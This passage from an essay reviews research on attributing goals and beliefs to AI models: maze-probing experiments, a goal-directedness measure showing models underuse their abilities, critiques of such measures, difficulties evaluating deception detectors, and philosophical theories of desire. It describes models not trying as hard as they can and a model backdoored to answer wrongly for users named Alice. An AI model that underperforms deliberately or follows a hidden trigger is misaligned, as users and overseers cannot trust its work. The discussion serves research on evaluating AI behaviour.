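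The evidence for that explanation is incomplete. The real maze predicted the model's steps slightly better than the decoded map did, with about 87 per cent of steps optimal. The researchers suggest that this is because the model's map is blurred, whereas they had to choose one square for the goal. Since there are only four possible moves, some mistakes would also fit a slightly wrong map by chance. In preliminary experiments, changing the activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probe read the map, did not change what the model did, whereas a similar intervention on the Othello network did change its behaviour. So the maze model contains information about where things are, but the researchers have not shown that it uses the information they decoded to choose its moves.

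### Trying less hard than one can

A poor result may mean that a system lacks the ability to reach a goal or that it makes little effort to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result possible with the system's abilities − random result).

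Suppose random choices would build a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and a model could reach 18 by using all its abilities but reaches 17. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gains 2 of the 3 centimetres it could have gained over random choices. A model with poor abilities still scores 1 if it uses them fully.

In one of their tasks, a model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of about 10 per cent. To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully in the main task. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

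Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and most did not make full use of their abilities. In a task that required two towers of similar height, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Conversation length did not generally explain the difference, because the Gemini models mostly did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer did not matter. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four kinds of task, which suggests that the measure captures something about the models and not only about the tasks.

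These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Everitt and colleagues also tested only goals they gave in the prompt. If earlier training had favoured short answers, a model that stopped measuring early may have been pursuing brevity at the expense of the tower. A low score shows that a system is not doing all it can for one goal, but the system may still be pursuing another with great persistence.

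### How much depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that any such score measures only how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen, not an objective property. In a maze without cheese, for example, a mouse that hunts for cheese and a mouse that wanders at random both score 0 for the goal of getting cheese. The observer also has to decide how specifically to describe the goal. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or relief from hunger, and "cheese" may or may not include mozzarella.

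A second mouse makes goals harder to infer. If both mice want the cheese and each can see what the other does, the best move for one depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or be bluffing. To tell which, the observer must model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

Observers choose which outcomes and circumstances to consider, but once MacDermott and colleagues have fixed these, nobody's preferences affect whether the mouse scores 0.19 or 0.69. Experiments can also address many of the finer questions. An observer can offer the mouse bread to test whether it is after cheese in particular, or put cheese in the next maze to test whether it was hunting in the empty one. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every possible test, someone who only wants predictions has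 no reason to choose between them. Bergman takes a similar view of the frog, whose state may indicate flies or food but certainly not helicopters.

Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. They would prefer to watch how groups of agents behave in realistic simulations. But anyone watching a simulation still has to choose which patterns to look for.

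They are also sceptical of looking for goals inside a system, as Xu and Rivera (2024) do in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. Xu and Rivera start from the idea that rare rewards require planning far ahead. As a rough counterpart in language models, they trained some copies of a model to predict only one randomly chosen word fragment in each text, and others to predict every fragment. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart by their activations, even on new texts. But predicting one random fragment does not obviously require more planning than predicting them all, so it is doubtful that the classifier detects goals.

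Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can realise the same goal in entirely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave their raw parameters to a classifier, which did no better than chance at identifying the task each network had learned. This is a good reason not to expect a universal sign of a given goal, but it does not count against studying the activations of one model at a time, as Arghal and colleagues did.

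### Two unknowns

According to Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, beliefs, desires and actions form a triad, and anyone who knows two of them can make a reasonable guess at the third. We can often work out what an animal believes from what it does because we know roughly what animals want: to feed, flee, fight and mate. With a language model, we are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, so we can't determine either from a single action, as with the figure that stepped right.

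Two further features of language models make it harder to infer goals from their behaviour. First, changing the prompt can alter what a model seems to believe or start it playing a part, and the two may look alike from outside. Second, we can check a person's words against her actions, but a model that only converses does nothing except produce text. If it contradicts itself, we have no other behaviour to help us decide between the two statements.

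Smith and colleagues recommend testing such ascriptions by varying the situation, rather than dismissing them. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, that supports the simpler explanation. Similarly, they think a language model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice is probably responding to a trigger, not trying to make Alice believe anything. A mechanical description predicts the model's behaviour at least as well as a goal does, so by Dennett's policy we should not ascribe the goal.

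They also suggest studying models that act as well as talk, since deleting a file provides evidence that a remark about the file does not. The maze experiment reduces the uncertainty by stating the goal, showing the model the entire maze and looking for its beliefs in its activations. None of these methods will remove every ambiguity. If a man says he left his keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, but we can still predict that he will not search the office for it.

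### From a goal to a desire

Someone who ascribes a goal to a system to predict what it will do is making a claim only about its behaviour, including its behaviour in situations that have not arisen. Ascribing a function, or a goal in Butlin's sense, means making a claim about how the thing came about or what it contributes now. None of these claims implies that anything in the system wants the outcome, understands it or feels anything about it; a network may learn to win a game, for example, without enjoying it.

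Some philosophers think a real desire requires only the right pattern of behaviour. On Robert Stalnaker's account, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Dennett likewise wrote that a system whose behaviour we can predict well from the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Freire and colleagues read him more cautiously, as recommending a strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. That reading suits an engineer who wants to use the stance without deciding whether the system really has beliefs and desires, but it is weaker than what Dennett wrote.

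Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test these theories on characters in Smallville, a simulated town. Each character combines a language model with a text file of its memories, aims and plans. One character aimed to plan a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans. These conversations have little in common apart from the party. On the behavioural view, the character wanted to hold a party, and nothing about its inner workings or experience could show otherwise.

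Others hold that a desire must be an inner state that represents what the agent wants. Jerry Fodor required states that have content, cause behaviour, and mostly obey the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Smallville characters pass this test too, since their files contain English sentences about what they want, and these sentences affect what they do. Whether the CoinRun network passes is less certain. It ran to the right, but if it did so without representing the right-hand end as something to reach, then on this view it had no desire to get there.

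A table that stores a language model's answers to a long list of questions shows why inner structure might matter. The table answers any question on the list exactly as the model would, but it does so by looking up entries, and few people would say it has beliefs. A defender of the behavioural view can reply that dispositions have to cover new questions too, and that the table fails on those. This reply works for any table that someone could build, but not for an imaginary one with an entry for every possible conversation. The defender must either accept that the imaginary table has beliefs or admit that what happens inside matters.

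A third group requires consciousness. On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a system that feels nothing has no desires. Eric Schwitzgebel's view of belief is less strict. He counts dispositions to have experiences, to act and to think as parts of a belief, so a system with only the last two would be a borderline case. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object to the hedonic theory that a person could act from duty without expecting any pleasure. They add that if aliens visited us, we could know that they had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious.

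The alien example shows that we can ascribe desires to creatures without first settling whether they are conscious, but perhaps only because we would assume that creatures that behave so much like us also have feelings. Few experts make that assumption about machines. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which about 3 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1 per cent chance that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, and 25 per cent that they would by 2034.

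Even in people, a reliable pattern of behaviour may not be enough for desire in the full sense. Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that made him turn on any radio he saw was off. We could predict his behaviour by saying that he wants radios to be on, yet he might see nothing good in it. Chris Heathwood distinguishes such a disposition from genuine attraction, and uses the distinction to argue that only getting what genuinely attracts us makes our lives go better. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that attraction might consist in reaching an aim by normal reasoning from one's basic goals. The Smallville character could then have it, but probably could not if attraction requires feeling. An engineer doesn't need to settle what attraction requires to find out whether the maze model will go for a useless key, but we do need to settle it to know whether losing the key would be bad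 for the model.
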